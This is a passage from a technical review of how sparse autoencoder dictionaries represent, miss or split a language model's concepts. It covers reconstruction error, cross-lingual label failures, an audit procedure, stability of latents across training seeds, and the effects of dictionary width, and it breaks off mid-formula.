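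Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a general version. If a feature needs *d* dimensions and at most *k* latents can fire for it, with *k* smaller than *d*, the number of latents needed grows at least as fast as

$$\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

as the permitted error ε shrinks. They also show that penalizing the size of the latents' values, as ReLU dictionaries do, favors extra latents even when a few would be enough. That second result doesn't cover TopK dictionaries. In a dictionary for Mistral 7B, they picked out 77 latents that responded to the names of months, and the 12 most important accounted for only 28% of that group's activity.

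Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways a dictionary can represent such a curve. A small fixed group of latents may cover all of it, separate latents may each cover one stretch, or many overlapping latents may share it so that no small group is enough. They trained five kinds of SAE on Llama 3.1 8B and mostly found the overlapping kind. When the concept was calendar years, some latents responded to the last digit, and so fired on every tenth year, while others responded to the decade. An auditor looking for a single "year" latent could miss all of them.

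Bhalla and colleagues tried to find the rest of such groups for colours, days and temperatures. Looking for latents with similar directions failed, and measuring how often one latent fired when another did worked better. They also had good results with an Ising model, a statistical model that estimates the direct link between each pair of latents after accounting for all the others. It can detect latents that tend not to fire together, such as those for separate stretches of a curve. The comparison used only three latents per concept, and the researchers call this kind of grouping a workaround because many latents respond to more than one thing.

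### What the reconstruction error contains

A linear function of the activation can predict part of the reconstruction error, which would be impossible if the error were random noise. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) fitted such functions for dictionaries from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, explaining between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the dictionary. They take this to mean that dictionaries mostly fail to learn some large parts of the activation space.

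In the middle layers of Gemma, the predictable part of the error shrank as dictionaries of similar L0 got wider, while the unpredictable part stayed about the same size. Engels and colleagues therefore suspect that the features a dictionary hasn't yet learned are mostly in the predictable part. They also trained a new SAE on each part, and the latents of the one trained on the unpredictable part were less interpretable, which fits this explanation. If they are right, a linear probe on the error has a good chance of finding a missed concept.

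The encoder could also fail to activate a latent that would have helped. When Engels and colleagues replaced the encoder with a slower search for a good combination of latents for each activation, the unpredictable error fell only slightly. A wider dictionary may not help much either, because the wider dictionaries mostly reconstructed the same tokens poorly as the narrower ones did.

### Labels and changes of wording

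A latent can track a concept that its label doesn't mention, so a search of the labels misses that latent. A label can also be too broad, so a latent labelled with the concept may not fire on the audit's texts if they are in a different language from the examples used to write the label.

In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) measured this for Gemma 3 27B with Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries and Neuronpedia labels, using 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian. Serbian is written in both Latin and Cyrillic script, and software can convert between them without loss, so Karne could change the script while keeping the words the same. Karne selected latents that fired on both an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it, and whose labels described meaning. The table gives the percentage of cases in which these latents failed to fire on another version of the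 sentence.

| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin script | Serbian, Cyrillic script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8 | 16.6 | 20.8 | 21.3 |
| 31 | 9.2 | 13.7 | 20.4 | 22.6 |
| 40 | 9.1 | 15.6 | 22.2 | 25.9 |
| 53 | 7.3 | 15.4 | 25.6 | 34.6 |

At layer 53, the latents missed Serbian about four times as often as reworded English. A latent labelled "Olympic athletes" fired on the other versions of a sentence about a Polish skier but not on the Serbian Cyrillic version. Labels from two models gave almost the same results, so the problem probably lies in how the latents behave rather than in one model's poor labelling.

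Karne chose the latents because they fired on English and Russian. This exaggerates the gap between those languages and Serbian, but not the gap between the two scripts. The test also used only the last token of each sentence, so a latent that fired earlier counted as a miss. An auditor who takes each latent's maximum activation over the whole text might see fewer misses.

Even small changes within English can switch off many latents. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, recorded which latents were active on a noun in a sentence such as "This is a shovel" and added up to five adjectives. Typically, 20% to 60% of the noun's latents stopped firing, though they had expected most to stay active because a yellow shovel is still a shovel.

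Absorption, in which a latent for a more specific phrase replaces the general one, may explain only some of these losses, because Bolik and colleagues saw similar losses in Matryoshka dictionaries, whose design should reduce it. In the middle layers, about 60% of the lost latents had been active at an earlier layer. Most of these had values close to zero on the noun itself before the threshold was applied, so the signal had faded rather than being strongly opposed.

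In the same study, the overlap between the latents active for a category and those active for one of its members was essentially unrelated to people's ratings of how typical that member is (a robin, for example, is a more typical bird than a penguin). Raw activations also reproduce these ratings poorly, so the dictionary may not be the cause. Either way, an auditor can't use a change in the set of active latents to measure how much the meaning has changed, and should test a concept in several wordings before deciding that it has no latent.

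### Four tests in order

The drug dosage example, with invented results, shows how the tests work together. Suppose an auditor finds no label that mentions dosages. The best latent, labelled "numbers with units", fires on 50 of 100 held-out positives and 8 of 100 hard negatives. If it has the same value every time it fires, its AUROC is 0.71, below the auditor's passing mark of 0.80.

The auditor trained a linear probe on the raw activations to separate dosages from other medical numbers. The probe has an AUROC of 0.97 on held-out texts, so the activations contain information that distinguishes the two. If it had scored near 0.5, the auditor would have needed to try other layers and more examples. Even repeated failure wouldn't show that the model lacks the concept, because the model could store it in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

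**2. The next test repeats sparse probing with several latents together.** Five latents reach 0.90 and twenty reach 0.94, compared with 0.80 for twenty latents from a control dictionary, so the dictionary has kept most of the information. This probe and the raw one should use the same tokens, because Lamsiyah and colleagues report that SAE probes that combined several tokens seemed to have an advantage, but it shrank when the raw probes could combine tokens too.

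**3. Probe the reconstruction error.** A new probe trained on the error alone scores 0.85, which might suggest that the dictionary has lost the concept. But if a dictionary reconstructs 80% of a concept's strength, the other 20% is in the error, where a probe may still read it easily. The auditor can find out how much is there by reusing the raw probe's direction, **w**, and splitting its score exactly:

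$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{d}_i) + \mathbf{w}\cdot(\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}).$$

Here **d**ᵢ is the direction of latent *i*. The offset is the same for every text, so any difference in score between texts comes from the latents or the error. In the French court ruling example, a probe for sarcasm with the direction (0, 0, 0, 1) would score 0.2, all of it from the error. For the dosage probe, the average score is 4.0 higher on positives than on negatives. Latents account for 3.5 of this and the error for 0.5, so most of the signal is in the dictionary.

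**4. Search by activation instead of by label.** At the tokens that state a dosage, the auditor ranks the latents by their contributions to the probe's score, fᵢ(**x**)(**w** · **d**ᵢ), and then reads texts that activate the top ones. This test comes last because some latent will always rank first, so the ranking means little until the earlier tests have shown that the dictionary contains the concept. In this example, the "numbers with units" latent contributes most on half the positives. On the others, which mention common drugs such as paracetamol and warfarin, it doesn't fire, and a latent for the drug contributes instead.

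This looks like absorption. To confirm it, the auditor can ask the model about the dose and switch off the drug's latent twice, first unmodified and then with the probe's direction removed from the latent. Chanin and colleagues did this for "short". If only the first change affects the answer, the drug's latent carries dosage information that the model uses.

Other patterns of results support different conclusions:

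| Raw probe | Several latents | Main source of the raw probe's score | Search by activation | What this supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | No conclusion about the dictionary or about absence from the model |
| Succeeds | Succeed | Latents | One latent fires throughout the concept under another label | The concept has a latent, and the label search missed it |
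| Succeeds | Succeed | Latents | A general latent is off where specific ones fire | Absorption, if switching off the specific latents confirms it |
| Succeeds | Succeed | Latents | Many latents each cover part of the concept | A concept spread over many latents |
| Succeeds | Do no better than the control | Latents | Many small contributions | A concept spread over more latents than the probe used, so the auditor should add more |
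| Succeeds | Do no better than the control | Error | No latent contributes much | A concept that the dictionary failed to capture |

In the last case, the concept may have been too rare in the training text, or its signal too faint, for any latent to fire. Counting how often the concept occurs in that text helps separate these explanations, because rarity is an unlikely cause if the concept is common. If the text isn't public, the auditor can compare the two retrained copies instead.

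## How far the result depends on one training run

An auditor may find no latent for a concept because of the random weights the dictionary started from. To check, the auditor can train another dictionary with a different seed, or use one from the same suite if it was published, and see whether the latent is still missing. The auditor then needs a way to match latents between the two dictionaries, and has to decide how much a few runs can prove.

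### Matching latents between dictionaries

Latent 500 in one dictionary has no connection to latent 500 in another, because training puts latents in an arbitrary order. Researchers therefore match latents across dictionaries by direction. The nearest-neighbour rule pairs each latent in dictionary A with the latent in dictionary B that has the highest cosine similarity to it, so several latents in A can be paired with the same latent in B. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity.

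Suppose latent A1 has a similarity of 0.95 to B1 and 0.30 to B2, while A2 has 0.80 to B1 and 0.20 to B2. The nearest-neighbour rule pairs both A1 and A2 with B1. The Hungarian algorithm pairs A1 with B1 and A2 with B2, even though the similarity of the second pair is only 0.20. Cases like this seem uncommon. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) tried both methods in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, and the two sets of matched latents overlapped by 98%.

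Either method needs a threshold, and the usual one is a cosine similarity of 0.7, an angle of about 46 degrees. Paulo and Belrose count a latent as shared only if comparing encoder directions and comparing decoder directions both give it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Gerasimov and colleagues compare only decoder directions.

*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) proves that two latents can have identical directions yet never fire together, or be at right angles yet always fire together. Matched latents usually do fire together, however. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026), the values of matched latents in Pythia-70m had a median correlation of 0.90 across tokens, compared with a median of 0.03 or less for the next-best candidate.

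Switching off the latents is a harder test. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, switched off a latent in an image model, separately switched off its match from another seed, and compared the changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the original change. Between 12% and 70% of matched pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and width. No pairs passed when Li shuffled the matches or used a dictionary with random directions.

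The usual threshold is too loose for this purpose. Li shows that the same error, measured at the layer being edited, is

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho,$$

where *c* is the cosine similarity of the two directions, *ρ* is the cosine similarity of the latents' values across tokens, and *r* is the ratio of their overall strengths. Even with *ρ* = 1 and the best possible *r*, the error is 1 − *c*², so it can't fall to 0.25 unless *c* is at least 0.87. A match at 0.7 is reasonable evidence that two runs learned something similar, but an auditor shouldn't expect the two latents to be interchangeable in an editing experiment.

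Some latents have only a partial match in the other dictionary. Suvorikova and colleagues handle these with optimal transport, which can divide a latent's activity among several partners. They compared two latents from different seeds that both fired most strongly on "mom", "dad" and "my". The method assigned almost 99% of the first latent's activity to the second, but this accounted for only 55% of the second's activity. The second latent was much broader, which a yes-or-no matching rule would miss.

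### How much two runs have in common

Paulo and Belrose trained two dictionaries with 32,768 latents on the output of one MLP in Pythia 160M, using the same text in the same order. Only 42% of the latents were shared. For dictionaries with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. They then trained seven more dictionaries on Pythia, and on average 35% of a dictionary's latents had no match in any of the other eight. This unmatched share fell slowly as they added runs, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero.

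Shared latents had better labels on average, but many unshared ones were interpretable too. One unshared latent fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865. The latent matched to it in the other run had a similarity of 0.10 and fired on characters embedded in longer words. An auditor with only the second dictionary might have concluded that the model had no feature for those country names.

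Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Position*, reporting an average similarity of 0.80 between matched latents in TopK dictionaries. They argue that good training choices can make dictionaries consistent. Their figure is closer to Paulo and Belrose's than it looks. If 60% of latents matched perfectly and the other 40% had a similarity of 0.5, the average would be 0.80, but the 0.7 rule would count only 60% as shared.

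Song and colleagues found TopK more consistent than ReLU, while Paulo and Belrose found the opposite. Brzozowski and Chung (2026) mention in *Ablating Archetypes* that different numbers of dead latents might explain the disagreement, but they don't try to settle it. Consistency also fell with width in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), where 92% of latents had a match in dictionaries of 512 latents, compared with 55% in dictionaries of 32,768.

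All these comparisons may somewhat overstate how well runs agree. Paulo and Belrose, Song and colleagues, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all trained every run on the text in the same order, so only the starting weights differed. Lim and colleagues think the shared order probably makes latents easier to match. An auditor who retrains on reshuffled text might therefore find less agreement.

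### Reappearance probability

With two runs, a latent either has a match or doesn't. To measure how often each latent comes back, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK dictionaries on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 64. They took one dictionary as the reference and compared each of its latents with the other N = 95 dictionaries. The estimated reappearance probability of latent *i* is the share of those dictionaries that contain a match:

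$$\hat p_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\Big\{\max_j \cos\big(\mathbf{d}_i^{(0)}, \mathbf{d}_j^{(k)}\big) \ge 0.7\Big\}.$$

Here **d**ᵢ⁽⁰⁾ is the latent's direction in the reference dictionary, **d**ⱼ⁽ᵏ⁾ is the direction of latent *j* in dictionary *k*, and the bold **1** is 1 if the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. A latent with matches in 76 of the 95 dictionaries has a reappearance probability of 0.80. The average reappearance probability was about 0.75. Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent stable if this probability is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05.

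They repeated the measurement for other SAE designs on the same layer, with the same width:

| SAE type | L0 | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 48 | 0.882 | 8.0% | 56.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.7% | 52.3% |
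| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 29 | 0.841 | 4.9% | 62.4% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several sparsity levels. ReLU dictionaries were by far the most stable, but they reconstructed less of the activation at a similar L0. JumpReLU, which both Gemma Scope suites use, did well on both stability and reconstruction. At an explained variance of 0.902, it had 3.8% unstable latents, compared with 11.8% for TopK. Small differences between rows mean little because another table in the paper gives 8.0% unstable and 44.7% stable latents for what appears to be the same TopK setting at an L0 of 64.

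The model and layer matter as well. In TopK dictionaries of this width, 21.9% of latents were unstable at layer 4 of GPT-2 but only 1.3% at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. These figures are much lower than Paulo and Belrose's 35%, partly because the two groups used different models, sites, matching rules and numbers of runs. A latent that reappears in 10% of runs has a 43% chance of matching nothing in eight other dictionaries, so some of Paulo and Belrose's unmatched latents would probably have had a match in a larger collection.

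As Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training text from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share in their main setting fell and then levelled off at about 8%. An auditor therefore can't assume that a publisher's very long training run has removed the problem.

Checking whether latents reappear across seeds also helps distinguish a trained model from a random one, which interpretation scores do not do reliably. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights, few latents were stable and most were unstable, across a wide range of matching thresholds. The labels of those latents could still score highly, as Heap and colleagues had found for other random models. An auditor with dictionaries from several seeds can therefore use stability to catch a failure that high label scores would hide.

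### What the unstable latents do

Unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Among latents with reasonably accurate labels, "substring" appeared in 39% of the labels for unstable latents and 11% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% of the unstable latents' labels and 32% of the stable ones'. A typical unstable latent fired on words beginning with "Tro", and a typical stable one fired on "no longer" and similar negations. GPT-5 could tell the two groups apart with 88% accuracy from the labels alone.

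Gerasimov and colleagues then tested how much each group contributes. They removed either a set of stable latents or four times as many unstable ones, to allow for the unstable latents' lower activity. Removing the unstable latents barely changed explained variance and had a modest effect on next-token prediction. Removing the stable latents did considerably more damage.

This is reassuring about the dictionary as a whole, but less so about any one concept, because losing a rare one would not noticeably change either average. Suvorikova and colleagues also found that in dictionaries for three small models, the least active latents, which together had 10% of the total activity, accounted for 28–40% of the measured difference between seeds.

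### Lost concepts or different axes

Latents may vary between training runs because each run learns some concepts and misses others. Paulo and Belrose found interpretable latents in only some runs, which they take as a sign that any single run is probably missing some concepts. If so, failing to find a concept in one dictionary is weak evidence that the model lacks it, and further runs should recover some of the missing concepts.

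The alternative is that the runs cover the same region of activation space but divide it up differently. For example, suppose one dictionary has latents along (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another has latents along

(2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3) and (2/3, −1/3, 2/3).

Each set consists of three directions at right angles, and both span the same three-dimensional space. But no direction in one set has a similarity above 0.67 to any direction in the other, so the 0.7 rule finds no matches at all. (Latent values can't be negative, so real dictionaries would need extra latents to cover the whole space.)

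Bhalla and colleagues expect different training runs to learn different latents for concepts that lie on a curve. One run might have a latent centred on Wednesday and another a latent centred between Wednesday and Thursday, and both sets of latents could represent the week equally well. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that, for some dictionaries, even two SAEs with exactly the same directions can activate different latents while both reconstruct the data well.

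Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence for this reading in GPT-2. The main dimensions spanned by the unstable latents of one dictionary also accounted for most of the variation among the unstable latents of another. To test whether a shared region could cause instability, they made artificial data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features confined to a single plane. Latents for those 20 features reappeared only about a quarter of the time, while latents for the other 80 reappeared in nearly every run. The runs still recovered much of the plane itself.

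The real region is much larger than a plane. By the researchers' measure, the unstable latents effectively use 59–65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, or roughly 450 to 500, compared with about 620 for equally large samples of stable ones. Two dictionaries could share a region that size and still differ in many individual concepts. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show that every unstable latent arises this way, and each explanation may well be true of some latents.

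If one dictionary has a latent for a concept and another doesn't, an auditor can run the four tests for a missing latent on the second dictionary to find out why. If several of its latents detect the concept together, the dictionary has kept the information but divided it differently, whereas if the signal is mostly in the reconstruction error, the dictionary has lost the concept. The distinction matters less to an auditor who needs a single latent to name or monitor, because the second dictionary doesn't provide one in either case.

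### What a few runs can prove

Suppose an auditor trains three dictionaries with different seeds, and no latent in any of them passes the test for some concept. Let *q* be the probability that a new run with the same settings would cover the concept. If the seeds are independent, the chance of three misses is (1 − *q*)³. The 95% upper bound is the value of *q* at which three misses would happen only 5% of the time:

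$$(1-q)^3 = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q = 1 - 0.05^{1/3} \approx 0.63.$$

A concept missing from all three dictionaries could still appear in up to 63% of training runs, at 95% confidence. The upper bound is 95% after one miss and 28% after nine. Lowering it to 5% takes 59 runs that all miss the concept, which few auditors could afford. Likewise, a concept that all three dictionaries cover could be missing from up to 63% of runs.

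Here *q* refers to the concept, not the probability that any one latent reappears. Different runs may cover the same concept with latents that don't match, so a concept can reappear more reliably than the latents that represent it. The bound also applies only to runs with the same settings, and if they all use the same text order, it doesn't cover runs with another order.

It's tempting to go further and estimate how many latents there are to find. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. If the catches contain *n*₁ and *n*₂ fish, of which *m* appear in both, the estimate is *n*₁*n*₂/*m*. Paulo and Belrose's two Pythia dictionaries had 32,768 latents each and shared 42% of them, or about 13,760, which gives

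$$\frac{32{,}768 \times 32{,}768}{13{,}760} \approx 78{,}000 \text{ distinct latents.}$$

The nine-run experiment shows that this number is far too low. About 35% of each dictionary's latents, roughly 11,500, had no match in any other run. The nine runs together therefore have about 103,000 latents that appear in only one run, in addition to the shared ones.

The method fails mainly because it assumes that every latent is equally likely to appear in a run. If each one had a 42% chance of appearing in any run, only about 1% of a dictionary's latents would be missing from all eight others, instead of the actual 35%. Some latents appear in most runs and others in almost none. The common ones make up most of the overlap between two runs, so the method underestimates the total. Training every run on the same text in the same order may increase the overlap further.

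The estimate also depends on the matching threshold, since a stricter one would reduce the overlap and raise the total. Worse, it assumes a fixed population to count. If runs use different axes for the same region, they can keep producing new directions indefinitely, and the number of distinct latents is a poor guide to how many concepts the model represents. An auditor shouldn't use a figure like 78,000 to estimate what share of a model's features a dictionary has found.

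### Estimating stability from one run

Most published dictionaries come without other seeds, so auditors can't measure reappearance directly. Lim and colleagues tested whether they could predict it from a single run. They trained TopK dictionaries of 8,192 latents on Pythia-70m with three seeds. They called a latent stable if it had a match in both other runs and unstable if it had a match in neither. They then trained a simple classifier on six measurements of each latent:

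- how often it fires
- its average value when it fires
- how much the reconstruction error grows when it is switched off
- the length of its encoder direction
- its encoder offset
- its average similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary, which they call neighbour crowding

The classifier had an AUROC of 0.869, compared with 0.610 for firing frequency alone. Neighbour crowding was the best single measurement, at 0.816. Latents in crowded regions were more stable. The researchers had expected them to be less stable, because they thought runs could more easily learn different directions in a crowded region.

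That result seems to conflict with the idea that runs choose arbitrary axes within a shared region. Lim and colleagues found that matched latents fired on the same tokens, and that the agreement was strongest in the most crowded regions. The matched latents therefore seem to be the same from run to run, rather than matching only because a latent in a crowded region has more chances of a match above 0.7. The unmatched latents may still differ only in their choice of axes.

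An auditor most needs to know how well the classifier works on a different model. Without retraining, it had an AUROC of 0.846 on Pythia-160m and 0.819 on Pythia-410m. On GPT-2 small, it scored 0.414, worse than guessing, because one of the measurements varied 142 times as much as in Pythia-70m. Rescaling each measurement to GPT-2's own range, which requires no other seeds, raised the score to 0.772. A classifier trained on GPT-2's own stability labels reached 0.823.

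These scores probably overstate how well the method would work in an audit. Lim and colleagues left out the hard cases, latents that matched in only one of the other two runs, and also left out latents that fired fewer than 100 times in 1.31 million tokens. A latent for a rare concept could easily fall below that limit. Accuracy also fell when the dictionaries had trained for different lengths of time, and a classifier fitted after 50 million tokens scored only 0.697 on dictionaries trained on a billion. The researchers haven't tested the method on JumpReLU dictionaries, so its accuracy on Gemma Scope is unknown.

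An auditor can still use the predictor to decide which latents need more checking. If a latent has a low score or a label about word fragments, the auditor has reason to test the concept in another dictionary before relying on that latent. A high score can't replace that test. The predictor scores only latents that exist, so it can't estimate whether another run would have found a missing concept.

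### Training more consistent dictionaries

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, recommends reporting stability across seeds alongside reconstruction loss. Several groups have also tried to make training more consistent.

*Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) requires every latent's direction to be a weighted average of real activations, and reports more stable dictionaries for image models. Brzozowski and Chung attribute this stability to the starting point. All runs began with the same decoder directions, obtained by clustering the activations, so the dictionaries were identical before training and had little chance to diverge.

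To separate the two effects, Brzozowski and Chung trained dictionaries on Pythia-160m and measured the average distance between matched latents, where 0 means identical directions. Ordinary TopK dictionaries with random starts ended 0.200 apart, and archetypal ones ended 0.170 apart. Ordinary dictionaries that shared the archetypal starting point ended 0.112 apart and reconstructed the activations much better than the archetypal ones. In a separate experiment where both designs had random starts, the archetypal dictionaries converged at about half the speed of the ordinary ones.

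An auditor who sees a publisher's stability figure should therefore ask what the publisher varied between runs.

Another approach penalizes large weights. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026), such a penalty raised the share of working latents that appeared in all three runs from under 2% to about 35%. But the penalty also left most of the dictionary inactive. In one setting, only 1,699 of 16,384 latents still worked, so the number of shared latents rose less sharply, from at most about 330 to about 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that training a smaller dictionary would have much the same effect.

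The encoder may also contribute to the differences between training runs, since it must compute each latent's value in a single step. *Beyond SAEs* replaces it with a search for the best combination of latents for each activation. Averaged over two language models and two image models, this improved the consistency of directions by 17.6% and of latent values by 35.9% over the average of six SAE designs. Compared with the best existing design on each measure, the gains were 1.9% and 13.3%. The method takes more computation to train, and the researchers tested it only on small models.

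Pooling several ordinary runs is probably more practical for an auditor who can train a few dictionaries. Gerasimov and colleagues collected the latents from several seeds, removed near-duplicates and kept the 16,384 with the highest reappearance probabilities. After brief further training on about 2 million tokens, the new dictionary explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one and scored slightly better on one-latent probing (0.673 against 0.656).

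A pool that keeps only the most reproducible latents may discard those that represent rare concepts. When searching for missing concepts, it makes more sense to keep every latent, as *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2025) does when it combines whole dictionaries by averaging their reconstructions. The larger pool also makes chance matches more likely, so the auditor should repeat the search on the whole pool with shuffled labels.

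## How far the result depends on dictionary size and sparsity

Repeating an audit with dictionaries trained from different seeds doesn't test whether a wider or sparser dictionary would have changed the result. Width and L0 both affect which concepts have a latent, and not always in the same direction. A wider dictionary usually gains latents for specific concepts but can lose latents for general ones.

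### Coverage and frequency

The best-known evidence comes from three dictionaries that Anthropic researchers trained in 2024 on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. To test whether a dictionary had a latent for a concept, they gave the model a short prompt such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", took the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token, and had Claude label each one. A human rater then judged whether any label specifically described the concept.

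Claude could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs in the widest dictionary. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because the test misses latents that rank below fifth or have poor labels.

Whether a concept had a latent depended heavily on how often it came up. The researchers checked 100 to 200 single-word names in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables) and counted how often each name occurred in text like the SAE's training data. For each dictionary, they found the frequency at which a concept had a 50% chance of having its own latent. It was slightly below one over the number of working latents:

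$$f_{50} \approx \frac{1}{N_{\text{working}}}.$$

Only about 12 million latents in the widest dictionary worked, so its threshold was a little below one occurrence in 12 million tokens. If the same relation held for Gemma Scope 2 and every latent worked, a dictionary with 16,384 latents would have an even chance of covering a name that occurs once in about 16,000 tokens, and a dictionary with a million latents would have the same chance for a name that occurs once in a million tokens.

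It isn't clear why common concepts were more likely to have latents. The SAE's training text closely resembled Claude's, so the reason may be that the SAE was trained on more examples of them or that Claude had learned them better.

### One latent becoming several

Some latents in a wider dictionary replace a more general latent from a narrower one, which is called feature splitting. The narrowest Claude dictionary had one latent for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the widest had eleven, which were more specific. Other latents had no general counterpart in the narrower dictionary. The two wider dictionaries contained a group of earthquake latents, for example, but the researchers found nothing related near them in the narrowest.

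Splitting can make a concept fail the coverage test. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, give the example of a punctuation latent that splits into latents for periods, commas and question marks. Suppose the auditor's positive examples contain equal numbers of the three. A latent that fires on all punctuation and nothing else has an AUROC of 1. After the split, the best single latent fires on only a third of the positives, so its AUROC is ½ + ½ × ⅓ = 0.67, and no single latent passes. The auditor can still detect punctuation perfectly by checking whether any of the three latents fires.

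Absorption can also appear as width grows. Bussmann and colleagues trained dictionaries on a small model trained on children's stories. In a dictionary with 300 latents, one latent fired on female words, including "she", "girl" and the name "Lily". The closest match in a dictionary with 1,000 latents did not fire on "Lily", which had its own latent.

### Stitching dictionaries together

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) measured how much of a wider dictionary is missing from a narrower one. Their method, stitching, adds one latent from the wide dictionary to the narrow dictionary's reconstruction and measures the change in error. If the error falls, the latent supplies something the narrow dictionary lacked, and they call it a novel latent. If the error rises, the latent probably duplicates something already in the reconstruction,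 and they call it a reconstruction latent.

The French court ruling example shows both cases. Its reconstruction had a squared error of 0.04 because it left out the sarcasm. Stitching in a sarcasm latent with a value of 0.2 would reduce the error to zero, but stitching in a second French latent with a value of 5.0 would double the French component and raise the error to 25.04.

Trying every combination of latents would take too much computation, so Leask and colleagues compared the latents' directions instead. In GPT-2 small, they counted a latent as novel if its cosine similarity to every latent in the narrower dictionary was below 0.7. They lowered the threshold to 0.4 for two Gemma Scope dictionaries, which makes the results for the two models hard to compare.

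One study's GPT-2 dictionaries ranged from 768 to 98,304 latents. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 (43%) had no close match in the smallest. One of these fired on "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smallest dictionary had a similarity of only about 0.3. On tokens where it fired, the smallest dictionary's error was 0.59 higher than on other tokens, while the second-smallest dictionary's error was 0.29 higher. Bussmann and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, estimate that about a third of latents are novel when dictionary size doubles.

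Leask and colleagues then turned each dictionary into the next wider one in two stages. They first added the novel latents, which increased the number of latents active on each token. They then swapped groups of latents in the narrow dictionary for similar latents from the wide one, which on average reduced the number active. Both stages reduced the error on average. The wider dictionary therefore captures some new information and gives a sparser description of information the narrow dictionary already captured.

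Some latents from wide dictionaries each resembled several latents from narrow ones, so they looked more like combinations than fragments. Training for sparsity favors combinations because they allow fewer latents to be active at once. For example, if texts come in four languages and five genres, nine latents can describe any text with two active at a time. A dictionary with room for 20 latents can instead have one for each pair, such as French legal text, and then only one needs to be active.

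To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 latent directions of one GPT-2 dictionary. It had 2,304 units and used about four to rebuild each direction. The meta-SAE split a latent for Albert Einstein into units for science, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only the labels of the units used for a latent, a language model picked that latent's label from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The units also resembled the latents of an ordinary dictionary of about the same width.

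Leask and colleagues conclude that no single width gives a model's canonical units, meaning a set that is unique, complete and impossible to divide further. Narrow dictionaries miss features, and wide ones contain latents that can be divided into smaller units. The evidence for divisible latents is the weaker part of the argument. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the latents' directions, so much of the "Einstein" latent may be missing from the smaller units. Even an exact decomposition wouldn't show that the model uses those units to represent Einstein. The researchers are unsure whether canonical units exist and recommend trying several widths and choosing the one that suits the task.

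### The recovery principle

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg are more optimistic in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that each activation is a sum of a few features from one fixed list. From this they prove that a dictionary with the right sparsity will learn the most common features on the list even if it is too narrow to hold them all, a result they call the recovery principle. A wider dictionary keeps those features and adds rarer ones.

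Number the features from most to least common, and let *p*ᵢ be the share of inputs on which feature *i* is active. A dictionary of width *m* is certain to recover the feature if

$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j>m} p_j,$$

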